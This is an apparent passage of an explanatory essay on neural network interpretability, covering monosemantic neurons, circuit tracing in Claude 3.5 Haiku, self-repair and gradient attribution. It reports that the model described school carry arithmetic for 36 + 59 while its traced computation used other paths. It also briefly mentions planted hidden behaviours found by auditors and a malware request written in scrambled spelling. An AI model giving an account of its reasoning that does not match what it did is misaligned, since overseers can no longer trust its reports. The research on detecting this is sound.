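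Years later Cammarata looked again at the images that activate the neuron, searching for one thing they might all show, and saw a V shape. A cat's face is pointed, and so is the front of a car seen at an angle. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that foxes' faces and pool tables activate the neuron, but a Doberman's face and a snail's shell don't. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* mentions V-shaped flames, and reports that rounded shapes push the neuron's activity the other way. The pool tables and flames are the best evidence for the new reading, because if a cat detector and a car detector just happened to share a neuron, there would be no reason to expect it to respond to either.

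Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the revision makes clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. Both readings now accept that the neuron responds to both, but they differ over whether the pairing is arbitrary. The older description, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, also included cat legs, and it is less obvious how those fit the V shape.

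By Cammarata's count, InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons that each detect a pose that cars, dogs and other objects can share. People tend to describe pictures by naming the objects in them, so a pose neuron seems to respond to a list of unrelated objects. When Cammarata is stuck on a neuron, he asks how he would describe it without using groups of nouns.

He also withdraws a second piece of evidence from the 2020 paper, the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition, in which a car feature appears to spread into a set of neurons that detect dogs. Cammarata and Olah had assumed that the network stored the car feature as a combination of dog neurons and that later neurons read it back out. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. He knows of no published circuit that stores a feature this way and reads it back out.

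### Growth by offshoots

Cammarata's alternative to superposition is recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts during training to detect features related to those it already detects. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

Backpropagation could produce such a chain. The neuron for "iy" is already active on a text that contains "diy". If more activity there would lower the loss, the update raises the weight on every active input, including any that carry information about home repairs. A text with "do it yourself" contains some of the same information, so it now activates the neuron slightly, and further updates can strengthen the response. Each step leads to something similar, but a person who saw only the first and last would think the combination was random.

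Under superposition, by contrast, gradient descent puts features together because they seldom occur at the same time and so rarely interfere, regardless of what they are about. The five features in the pentagon had nothing in common, so that network could not have grouped them by similarity. Many other groupings would also have worked almost equally well, so the grouping reveals almost nothing about how the network uses its features. If recursive generalization is right, however, the grouping shows which things the network handles alike.

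If a network has too few neurons, superposition would make unrelated things share a neuron, while recursive generalization would make each neuron's concept broader. Cammarata trained image networks across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports the second outcome. In small networks, one neuron covered many kinds of car, while large networks had separate neurons that detected particular cars.

He also retrained InceptionV1 in its original form, which still produced messy late layers, and examined the least readable neurons he could find. Their responses spread to neighboring subjects instead of jumping to unrelated ones. He writes that the pattern holds everywhere he has looked. But his evidence is a set of individual cases, and almost any two things can be linked by a chain of small similarities. A stricter test would check whether the chains inside neurons are shorter or more natural than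 chains between randomly chosen things.

Evidence against superposition in one neuron doesn't rule it out elsewhere. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* points out that polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition. A network can also have readable neurons and still store further features as patterns across them. A new label for neuron 4e:55 doesn't affect Gorton's finding, made with an autoencoder, that InceptionV1 has curve detectors for orientations that no single neuron covers.

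### From InceptionV1 to language models

The strongest experiment in the essay concerns InceptionV1's last layer, where the original researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata rebuilt the network with the same size and training data, but added architectural improvements that other engineers had since developed to help deep layers learn. He found 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the rebuilt layer easy to interpret. Since the number of neurons did not change, a shortage of neurons, the usual explanation for superposition, cannot fully explain why the original ones were so hard to interpret.

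Individual neurons are less readable in some other image networks. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares neurons in AlexNet with principal components, the patterns across neurons along which activity varies most. Explanations based on the components were more complete and easier to understand. AlexNet is older than InceptionV1, so this fits Cammarata's view that early designs learned poorly. But it also means that whether neurons are readable depends on the network's design.

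The essay's evidence for language models consists of audits, including one of GPT-2 XL, which has 307,200 neurons. In 2023, when Cammarata worked at OpenAI, his project could interpret about 1.7 percent of them by its most generous measure. Using modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, so nearly all the doubt is about how he judged the neurons.

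The other audit covers Qwen3-32B, a newer open model, and counts poles instead of neurons. Neurons in many recent language models compute two weighted sums of the same inputs, g and u, and multiply them after passing the first through a smooth relative of ReLU:

activation = SiLU(g) × u

The first factor acts as a gate, close to zero when g is strongly negative and close to g when g is large. When the gate is open, the activation has the same sign as u, and the two possible signs are the neuron's poles. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 percent or so have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues don't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters.

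### What counts as one job

The rise from 1.7 to 90 percent impressed many readers, but the figures measure different things.

| Year | Network | What was counted | Standard | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-2 XL | Neurons | A machine-written description predicts the activity | 1.7% |
| 2026 | GPT-2 XL | Neurons (sample of 500) | One main meaning | About 70% |
| 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Poles | One main job | About 90% |

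The first two rows describe the same network, so the difference between them comes entirely from better tools and a different standard, not from cleaner neurons. The figures don't show how much each contributed. The last row uses a different network and counts each pole of a neuron separately, so a neuron with one job at its positive pole and an unrelated job at its negative pole counts as two successes. If 90 percent of poles pass, and a neuron's two poles pass or fail independently, both poles pass in only 81 percent of neurons. For reasons like these, thezvi denies that there was a like-for-like jump, but still considers the essay an important contribution.

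IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Cammarata describes one neuron that tracks the feeling of being proved right when something bought cheaply outperforms a costlier rival. A description that long can fit many different texts, which makes Nanda's objection understandable.

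Cammarata concedes part of this. He writes that the share of neurons that respond to only one thing depends on how many weak activations the auditor includes and what the auditor counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him, and a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He almost left out the overall score but kept it because early readers wanted a rough number. In small sets that he examined more closely, counting only strong activations, about 97 percent of cases were not arbitrary mixtures.

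He also replies that a neuron can look like a mixture because the observer's tools are poor. The *Titanic* neuron seemed to respond to unrelated things until he noticed that it often detects that the word "boat" is about to come. He had missed this because his tool analyzed only the preceding text. Another neuron, in a frontier model, responded mostly to "pr" but also to some Bengali and to web addresses containing base64 strings. The strings decoded to words with "pr", and translating the Bengali also produced "pr".

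Such cases show that some apparent mixtures turn out not to be mixtures on closer inspection, but he chose them as examples, so they don't show how often this happens. They also don't settle what should count as unity in a neuron. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists several standards that researchers use. A neuron might respond to a coherent set of inputs, reliably detect one concept, have a short description, play one causal role, or resist being split into smaller parts. The same neuron can meet one standard and fail another, so Nanda and Cammarata can look at the same activations and disagree about the label without disagreeing about any fact.

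### Tests of sparsity, description and prediction

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion paper, appeared on 10 November, with Cammarata as a co-author. It replaced the overall score with three tests that neurons could fail. The team ran the tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which many of the neurons are divided into groups called experts. A component called the router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to only a few experts.

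Tigges and colleagues also tested sparsity, meaning how many neurons matter at a time. For each token, they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2 percent to zero. The loss rose by 2.9 percent. This result addresses a concern from Elhage and colleagues' work on small networks, where neurons that responded strongly to one feature also responded weakly to others. If weak activations contribute little, a label for the strong ones covers most of what the neuron does. The average rise in loss was small, but the damage could still be larger on rare kinds of text.

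Independent work supports this. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found that neurons describe a language model's computation as sparsely as features from sparse autoencoders do. If that holds generally, training an autoencoder has one less advantage.

The 7.8 percent figure from Goodfire's test leaves out the model's shared expert, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues did not prune. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, inneratom-ai (2026) calculates that the model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons when the shared expert is included. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share needed for the same loss to 12 percent, which is still a minority but more than 7.8 percent.

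For the test of description, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier components drive a neuron on a given text and which later ones use its output. They then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one with a far larger causal effect than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

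Grouping of this kind could make almost anything look orderly. Heap and colleagues had shown the danger when their autoencoders scored about as well on random networks as on trained ones. The companion paper therefore includes baselines that use random directions, which are arbitrary weighted mixtures of neurons with no particular role in the network. If these mixtures had as few modes as real neurons, the apparent order would come from the grouping method. The case for neurons as natural units depends on their having clearly fewer modes than random directions.

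In the test of prediction, AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description. Another model then predicted from the description alone whether the neuron would activate in a passage, and it was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text. That comparison is fairly easy, because random text seldom mentions the neuron's subject, such as Colorado. Telling a passage that activates the neuron from one on a closely related subject would be harder.

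Simulation is a stricter test because it also checks what a description leaves out. The researchers silenced a neuron, then substituted activity that a model had predicted from the description, token by token. If the description missed one of the neuron's meanings, the predicted activity for that meaning would be missing too. Where the neuron's activity was high, the substitution undid 73 percent of the damage that such a substitution could possibly undo.

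Agents could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions identify something the neurons respond to, but weaker evidence that the neurons respond to nothing else. If a neuron responded to unrelated things, such as cats and cars, an agent who knew only about the cats could still activate it by writing about cats.

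### What a neuron adds to the output

All of these labels are based on what activates a neuron. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) starts instead from what a neuron outputs. Each neuron in a language model has a fixed list of numbers, its output vector, which it multiplies by its activation and adds to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap interpreted these vectors with a tool called the J-lens.

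One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pushes the output toward "John" both when the model is asked about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is asked who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention the name. Someone who looked only at the inputs would see hacking and scripture and conclude that the neuron was polysemantic, even though it promotes the same name in both cases.

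In the cases they sampled, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. This bears on superposition because if a neuron served two unrelated features, its fixed vector would push the output toward both whenever either was present, and other neurons would have to cancel the unwanted half. The finding concerns what a neuron adds on one occasion, so it doesn't rule out neurons that add one thing at their positive pole and something unrelated at their negative pole.

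Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them, so an analyst could use one set of labels for most of the network. Earlier research had suggested that a network represents a concept differently from layer to layer, in which case a label that fits a vector in one layer might be wrong in another.

The label "John" also shows that a correct label can explain little. The label is intelligible, and the network does use the neuron, so it meets two of the conditions for a step in a chain of reasons. But it doesn't explain why "John" is the right answer to a question about a Gospel.

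In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the same researchers tested the labels on practical tasks, where the results don't depend on what counts as one job for a neuron. Neurons selected by meaning generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Using output vectors to steer a model's behavior worked about as well as using trained methods. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviors that researchers had hidden in models.

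### How much of a model the labels cover

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. This is compatible with an audit in which 90 percent of poles have one main job, because a label covers only a small part of what a neuron does. Every neuron in GPT-2 XL has 1,600 incoming weights and 1,600 outgoing ones. A two-word label roughly describes what the neuron detects, but not how these weights produce the response or what later layers do with it. Nearly a third of the model's weights are in its attention heads, which contain no neurons of this kind.

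Cammarata argues that each neuron researchers explain limits the possible explanations of its neighbors, as in a crossword, and that larger models learn more specialized neurons, which are easier to recognize. He thinks understanding the whole network might even be easier than finding a vague concept such as deception among unlabeled neurons. He calls his final claim, that studying neurons directly might be most of what interpretability needs, highly speculative. Nobody has yet completely explained a large language model this way.

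Chris Potts of Stanford University told MIT Technology Review that the essay was little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier. He called it a hunch before the companion paper came out, and the word no longer fits the claims about sparsity and prediction, which rest on measurements. It still fits recursive generalization as an account of how networks in general learn, because the evidence for that is mainly neurons that Cammarata has watched grow.

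The results may also depend on what text the researchers use. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a LessWrong post, proposes testing the neuron descriptions on gibberish, tokens known to make models behave strangely, patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself, and attempts to get around its safeguards. A description that works on ordinary text might fail on these. Engineers most need explanations for unusual inputs, since on ordinary ones they can observe what the model does.

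inneratom-ai repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9 percent rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families of ordinary, non-expert models, though by a factor of only 1.4 in one of them. The reply does not test how many neurons have one main job, which its author plans to study separately.

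Nanda also objects that neurons can act together in ways their individual labels don't reveal. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. He therefore doubts that labels for single neurons can guarantee a complete picture, and argues that researchers also have to explain how neurons connect into circuits. Even with a perfect label for every neuron in the largest Gemma model, an engineer would have about 286,000 labels to consider for a single token, and would still have to work out how those neurons act together.

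## Can the path from an input to one output be followed step by step?

A correct label for a Texas feature doesn't show whether the feature helped produce an answer or was merely active at the time. To follow a path, an engineer also needs to know which features activated which others, and how much each contributed to the output.

In March 2025, Anthropic's interpretability team published circuit tracing, a method for following the path from an input to one output step by step. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how the method works, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model.

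### How circuit tracing works

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activity as features but doesn't reproduce the layer's computation, so it can't show how features in one layer lead to features in the next. Circuit tracing uses a related network called a transcoder, which takes the numbers that enter a layer of neurons and predicts what the neurons will output, using a few active features from a large learned list. Researchers can then replace the neurons with the transcoder. The resulting model, called a replacement model, does roughly what the original does with parts that are easier to read.

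A cross-layer transcoder lets a feature contribute to the outputs of its own layer and all later ones, which avoids repetition. One prompt asks which country is to Copenhagen as Croatia is to Zagreb. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contained a path of length seven made up only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed them into features in the first layer. The shorter path is easier to read, but it is unfaithful to the original model if that model builds up the signal over many layers.

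The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku copies the model imperfectly, even with 30 million features, of which about 235 are active for an average token. For a smaller, 18-layer research model, the best replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts, though the researchers had left out the easiest prompts.

To study a single prompt, they therefore correct the copy. They add an error term in each layer that supplies whatever the features missed, so the final output matches exactly. They also freeze the attention patterns, which set how much each attention head draws on each earlier token, and a rescaling step called normalization. The input to any feature t is then a plain sum over the earlier parts of the network, including the features, the tokens and the error terms:

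input to t = sum of (activity of s) × (weight from s to t)

The lender's two layers reduced to one formula in much the same way, once the applicant's inputs determined which neurons were on. The sum has the same limit as that formula, since it describes this prompt and may fail for another.

An attribution graph displays these contributions. Its points are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the likely outputs, and its arrows show how much each point adds to another. A short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program prunes the points that have little influence on the output. For one prompt about an acronym, the results depended on how much the program removed:

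| Points kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important points comes from features still in the graph rather than from error terms or pruned parts. A graph with 27 points is small enough to study in one sitting, but it leaves 42 percent of that input unexplained.

Researchers then label the remaining features by reading text that activates them, and group features with similar roles by hand. The resulting graph is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, they suppress or boost a group of features in the original model and check whether the other groups and the output change as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring these effects, so they couldn't adjust their interpretation to fit the results.

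### From Dallas to Austin by way of Texas

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the phrase "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would first work out that Dallas is in Texas. The model could have taken the same intermediate step, or it could have learned to output "Austin" after text that mentions Dallas and capitals.

Lindsey and colleagues found both routes in the graph, a longer one and a shortcut alongside it. In the longer route, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while the word "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital. The Texas features and the capital features together activate features that promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something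 that wasn't a capital.

The most convincing test replaced the middle step. The researchers took the features for California from a similar prompt about Oakland, activated them in the Dallas prompt and suppressed the Texas ones. The model then answered "Sacramento". If the shortcut alone had produced the answer, changing the state would have made no difference. This case therefore comes close to a chain of reasons, with a few intelligible steps that an experiment confirms the model uses. But the shortcut also contributed, so an account that mentions only Texas is incomplete.

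A medical example looks even more like reasoning. The prompt is a request for one further symptom to check in a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant and has pain in the upper right abdomen, a headache and high blood pressure. The model's answer was visual disturbances. In the graph, the pregnancy and blood pressure activate features for preeclampsia, a dangerous condition not named in the prompt, and these activate features for its other symptoms. When researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's answer changed to decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem instead.

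Another patient had swollen ankles and shortness of breath, and the model suggested asking about chest pain. That is a good question because severe chest pain helps distinguish a blocked coronary artery from heart failure. The graph contains features for both conditions, but Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had compared how likely chest pain was in each. It may just have produced a symptom associated with heart disease. An arrow between two features shows that one raised the other, which isn't enough for a doctor to judge whether the question was well chosen.

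Sometimes the step that explains a word occurs well before the model writes it. When asked for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the model ended the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, the line ended in "habit", and when they suppressed the rhyme, it ended in "jaguar", as Time reported. They found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

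### Two routes to 95

When Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 36 + 59 directly, it combines several paths instead of adding the last digits, carrying a one and adding the tens, as most people do. One path handles only the last digits, where a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" activates features for sums that end in 5. Other paths estimate the size of the sum with varying precision, and one of their features responds to sums near 92. Together, the paths determine the answer, 95, because it is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

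The features for pairs of digits are necessary because a single neuron or feature can't recognize a sum directly. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature that should respond whenever two numbers add up to 5. Its input is a weighted sum, so each number contributes separately. The inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 therefore have the same total as those for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If both correct pairs push the feature above zero, at least one of the wrong pairs does too. The network has to recognize particular pairs first and combine them in a later step, much as the exclusive-or network needed a hidden layer.

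Interventions mostly confirmed that the paths are separate. Suppressing the features for the last digit of either number shut down the last-digit path and left the estimate of size largely intact. Suppressing "ends in 6" made the model confidently answer 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should give 92, since 6 + 6 is 12, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against overinterpreting such numbers.

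When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the one, then add the tens. This explanation is short, intelligible and correct as arithmetic, but it isn't faithful to the model's own computation, because the graph shows no step that carries a one. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, while backpropagation separately shaped the circuits that do the adding.

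Addition also shows how easily researchers can mislabel a step. Ameisen and colleagues had concluded from ordinary text that one feature represented sums ending in 5. They corrected the label to "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" after running all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and seeing exactly when the feature was active. Researchers have no such complete set of inputs for features about medicine or harmful requests, so similar mistakes are harder to catch.

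### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They judged for themselves what counted as satisfying, and they chose the published cases from these successes. They say that even in the published cases, their account covers only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. According to Time, Anthropic also acknowledged that it took a few hours of human effort to understand a prompt of a few dozen words.

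The graph does not explain attention, which is a large gap. When the model picks answer B, 1945, in a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the output back to the letter B in the prompt. It does not show how the model singled out 1945, because that happened when the attention heads selected which tokens to draw on, and the method takes their selection as given. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) began to fill this gap by breaking an attention score down into contributions from pairs of features.

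Error terms can hide the crucial step too. Ameisen and colleagues used scrambled spelling to ask the model for malware, and it refused. Almost everything in the graph above the scrambled words was an error term, so they couldn't trace where the refusal came from. Transcoders learn from ordinary text, so they are likely to do worst on unusual inputs like this one.

Some outputs depend on features being inactive. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replies that it has no record of such a person. Features for "can't answer" are active by default when a user asks something, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher has to notice that the "can't answer" features are inactive, but the standard graph shows only active features. Lindsey and colleagues found these inactive features by comparing the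 two names. When they artificially activated the features for known answers, the model named a seemingly random sport for Batkin.

The replacement model may produce the same output as the original model through a different mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues checked this by making the same change in both models. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions. The differences grew over the following layers, so a long path through the graph is less trustworthy than a single arrow.

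Researchers can avoid this last problem by tracing the model's own neurons, but in Ameisen and colleagues' tests, neurons scored substantially worse than transcoder features on interpretability and on how much the graph explained. Arora and colleagues have since built a tracing method on neurons and applied it to the same kind of question about cities and capitals. Small sets of neurons carried out steps such as getting from the city to the state, and changing their activity changed the answer. Tigges and colleagues used a version of this approach, with subcircuits that group each neuron's roles. A public software library, *circuit-tracer*, produces transcoder graphs and runs the interventions on any model with trained transcoders.

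Better tools of this kind reduce the error terms and the hours of work. Three other obstacles would remain even with perfect labels, because they come from how networks compute.

### When many parts each do a little

The model from the 18-layer experiments completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". In the graph, the words "plays" and "sport" raise the scores for several sports, including football. Features for Jordan and other celebrities raise the score for basketball and lower the score for football. Neither path is enough by itself, and the answer comes from their sum.

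When many neurons contribute to such a sum, it is hard to name one as the cause of the output. If twenty neurons each add 0.3 to basketball's lead over football, the lead is 6. An engineer who switched them off one at a time would see the lead drop only to 5.7 each time and conclude that none of them mattered. Researchers have long cited this spreading of facts over many neurons as a reason not to study neurons individually.

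Shone and Dunlap tested how serious the problem is by switching neurons off. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. They think models recall facts along several paths that people can interpret.

This means the path is hard to follow more because it is long than because its steps are unintelligible. A person can't weigh a hundred small contributions, but if most of them concern basketball, "features related to basketball" is a fair summary. Ameisen and colleagues already group features this way by hand. Such a summary loses information when the contributions differ in ways that matter. In the lender's case, forty neurons that each respond to some aspect of an applicant's finances might include three that respond to the neighborhood. An analyst who labeled the whole group "finances" would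 miss the influence of the neighborhood, which an applicant could most reasonably object to.

### When other parts take over

When researchers remove a component from a network to find out what it does, other components often compensate. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the smallest version of GPT-2 completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They identified attention heads that copy "Mary" to the output. When they switched off all of these heads at once, the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell by only about 5 percent, because other heads that had contributed little before took over the copying.

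In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) observed the same behavior between whole attention layers. The effect appeared even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so favors networks that have backups. Dropout therefore can't fully explain the effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found that compensation on ordinary text is usually partial and varies widely between prompts.

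Because of backups, a head can produce an answer that the model would have given without it. The heads that copied "Mary" produced the answer, so a faithful explanation should include them. An engineer who relied on removal alone would leave them out, because removing them doesn't change the answer.

Attribution graphs are less prone to this mistake because their arrows measure what each feature contributed when nothing had been removed. The same problem arises when researchers test the graph by intervening on the model. Ameisen and colleagues keep attention patterns frozen in these experiments too, which prevents heads from compensating by drawing on other tokens. As a result, the experiments don't show how the model would behave if those patterns could change. In the work on unfamiliar names, Lindsey and colleagues had to change features by much more than their normal activity to get interesting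 effects, which they take as a sign that their circuit is incomplete.

### When several circuits fit

Exclusive or has more than one simple solution. The network described earlier computes h₁ − 2h₂, which amounts to "at least one input is on, but not both". Two other neurons could solve the task as follows:

g₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

g₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Their sum, g₁ + g₂, is 1 when one input is on without the other, and 0 otherwise. A larger network might contain all four neurons and average the two solutions:

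output = ½(h₁ − 2h₂) + ½(g₁ + g₂)

If an output above ¼ counts as yes, an analyst can delete either pair of neurons without changing any answer. A search for the smallest part of the network that reproduces its behavior would therefore find two circuits with different descriptions. The analyst couldn't choose between them by testing more inputs, because there are only four and both circuits get them all right.

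Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that this happens in trained networks. They trained networks on logical functions such as XOR (exclusive or), keeping the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same behavior, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. They also tried the opposite approach, starting from an algorithm and looking for where the network carries it out. More than one algorithm matched the same network, and one algorithm could match it in more than one place.

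Whether an explanation needs to be unique depends on its purpose. Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. The refused loan applicant does need one, because "your debts are too high" and "your income is too low" call for different responses, even if both rules would have refused the same people.

Their networks are tiny. Larger models give researchers more evidence for choosing between explanations, such as the effect of swapping Texas for California, but they also have more room for duplicates. Circuit tracing avoids the crudest form of this problem by including every active feature instead of searching for one sufficient set. Researchers still choose the type of transcoder, how much to prune and how to group features. The two versions of the Copenhagen path show that these choices can change the steps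 in the explanation without changing the output.

### Addition on a clock with 113 hours

Researchers have worked out almost everything that one small network does, so it avoids nearly all these difficulties. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer network, built like a language model, to add pairs of numbers from 0 to 112. Sums start again from 0 after 112, so 100 + 27 is 14. The network saw 30 percent of the possible pairs during training. It memorized these first and began to get the other pairs right only much later in training.

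The method it learned treats numbers as angles. On an ordinary clock, 9 o'clock is at 270 degrees and 5 hours are a turn of 150 degrees. Together they make 420 degrees, which is the same direction as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The network represents each number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is 360 degrees × k/113 for some whole number k, the frequency. Its attention heads and neurons then combine the two numbers, using identities from school trigonometry such as this one:

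cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

Finally, the output layer scores every possible answer c by calculating

cos(w(a + b − c))

The score is 1 for the right answer and less for all the others. With one frequency the margin is tiny, because some wrong answer always scores 0.998. The network adds up the scores for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which widens the margin. For example, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14, but if the five counted equally, its total would be only about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

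Nanda and colleagues found these waves in the network's weights and in the activity of its neurons. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made the network worse, while removing other frequencies did not. Networks trained from other random starts used the same method with different frequencies.

Large language models may do something similar. According to Ameisen and colleagues, Kantamneni and Tegmark found signs of a clock method in how these models represent whole numbers. The last-digit path in Claude 3.5 Haiku could be the part of this method that uses a ten-hour clock. But some features in that circuit, such as one for numbers that start with 95, don't fit a description in terms of waves.

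Nanda and colleagues' account is faithful, and a reader who remembers some trigonometry can follow it, so it explains how the network adds. But its steps are not reasons that a person would give for the answer. A person asked why 100 + 27 is 14 on this clock would say that 127 is 14 more than 113. The network never forms the number 127 or subtracts 113, and no one would defend the answer by saying that five cosines peak at 14. *Understanding AI from the Inside* counts quantities that a model uses consistently as concepts even when they match no human category, and notes that researchers have mostly studied the ones people readily understand. Nanda and colleagues could recognize the quantities in their network because mathematicians had already named sines and cosines. Correctly describing a step in a model that assesses loans or illnesses may require a quantity that no field has yet used.

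## Can heat maps or the model's own words supply the reasons?

A lender that can't follow the path through its network might still tell a refused applicant which parts of the application counted most. For almost any network, programs can score how much each part of the input counted. For photographs, they usually show the scores as a heat map, with the brightest colors on the pixels that counted most. Chatbot users can ask for an explanation in words. Both kinds of explanation are short and easy to read, but they may not accurately describe how the network reached its output.

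### Slopes for the inputs

Backpropagation can also continue past the first hidden layer to the inputs and compute a slope for each one. Training doesn't use these slopes because it changes the weights, not the photograph. To explain an output, backpropagation starts from that output instead of the loss. Each pixel's slope then shows how much a slight change in that pixel would change the output.

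For the refused applicant, the slopes are 3.45 for income, −5.42 for debt and −2.71 for missed payments, the same numbers as in the formula for the lender's network. They are exact for small changes, but they can be misleading about how the network arrived at its output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a tiny example:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so the gradient attributes none of the output to x, although x is the only input and caused the rise. In image networks, this flattening can make gradient maps highlight irrelevant pixels.

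Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the input with a baseline x′, such as a black image, and averages the slopes along the straight line between the two:

score of input i = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the line

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is ½, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1. The scores always add up to the output for the input minus the output for the baseline, a property called completeness.

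The choice of baseline can reverse the sign of a score. The lender could compare the refused applicant with an application full of zeros, or with someone who earns €60,000, spends 30 percent of it on debt repayments and has missed no payments:

| Baseline | Score for income | Score for debt | Score for missed payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 1.08 | −1.69 | 0 | −0.61 |
| Income €60,000, debt 30 percent | −0.45 | −0.55 | 0 | −1.00 |

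An income of €42,000 counts in the applicant's favor in the first row, where the baseline is no income, and against the applicant in the second. Both rows are correct, but each uses a different baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline for which the output is near zero, and a black image usually works for object recognition. Loan applications have no such obvious neutral case, and the lender's network would even approve the application full of zeros.

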